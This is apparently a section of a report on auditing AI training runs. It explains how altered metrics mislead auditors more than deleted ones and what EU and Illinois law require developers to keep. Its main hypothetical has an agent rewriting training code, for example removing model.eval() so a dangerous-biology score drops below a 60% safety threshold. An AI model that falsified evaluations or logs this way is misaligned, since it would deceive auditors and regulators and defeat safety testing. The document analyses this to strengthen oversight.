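No study seems to have tested how much of a run an auditor can reconstruct from these sources. An auditor can often use them to answer the question about compute and to find some evidence about incidents. For evaluations and training dynamics, they are useful mainly with checkpoints, because version control supplies the code for a replay. A team that has complete checkpoints, the original data and a known code version can recover most lost metrics, though the replay takes extra compute. Without the checkpoints, there is much less reason to rely on outside records.

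### Why an altered metric can mislead more than a missing one

Suppose a company has promised extra safety tests for any model that scores above 60% on questions about dangerous biology, and its new model would score 66%. If an agent deleted this evaluation, the auditor notices that the score is missing, runs the evaluation on the final checkpoint and gets 66%. If the agent removed `model.eval()`, so that dropout stays on during the evaluation, the recorded score might be 57%. The record looks complete and the score is below 60%, so the auditor has no obvious reason to rerun the evaluation.

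Protecting the records from later edits does not help, because the value was wrong when the program wrote it. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, makes a related point about hash chains, in which each record includes a hash of the one before. An intact chain and an exact replay show that nobody altered the stored record afterwards and it can be regenerated, but not that the program logged what actually happened during training.

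A replay can even confirm the wrong value. If the rewritten program divides the loss by 4 before recording it, an auditor who reruns that program will get the same 0.7. The replay by Xia and colleagues exposed the false update size because the reported number did not match the computation. To detect a faulty definition, the auditor has to calculate the metric with separate code or with the version from before the rewrite.

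An outsider who has never seen the old dashboard may not know that the project used to record the gradient norm, and so may not notice that it is missing. A list of expected records would reveal the gap.

Once someone finds the fault, the altered metric may be easier to repair than the deleted one. Multiplying each of the 100 recorded losses by 4 restores the original curve, whereas recovering 100 deleted losses would require a replay. This works only if the alteration is reversible. If the program recorded the loss from only one of four processes, the auditor cannot recover the average from that number.

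### What the law requires developers to keep

Current law mostly requires developers to describe how they trained a model and does not require detailed records of each run. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. This documentation must cover the training and testing process and evaluation results. Annex XI lists further contents, including the main design choices, the type and origin of the data, computing resources, training time and energy consumption. Some open-source models are exempt.

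A company could get much of the information on compute, time and energy from outside records. The list does not include loss curves, checkpoints or alerts, so the documentation could be complete even if a rewrite had removed several of the example loop's recording calls. An altered evaluation would be more serious, because the company could unknowingly give the authorities a wrong result.

The Act has a separate logging requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically while they operate, and providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Such logs could show how a hiring tool treated a particular applicant, but not how its developer trained the underlying model.

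The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which the similar laws in California and New York do not. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

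The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties on safety frameworks and public reporting. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for this. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

None of these provisions requires a developer to keep training logs, metrics or checkpoints. The right of access covers only materials that exist, so an auditor can't use it to get a metric that an agent stopped recording a year before the audit. A missing gradient norm would probably not matter to this audit, but a missing or altered evaluation could, because the developer has to explain in its framework how it assesses whether its models have dangerous capabilities.

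The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that published a wrong score because of an undetected rewrite might qualify for this exemption. That could depend on whether a court thought it reasonable to publish the score without checking how the program had produced it.
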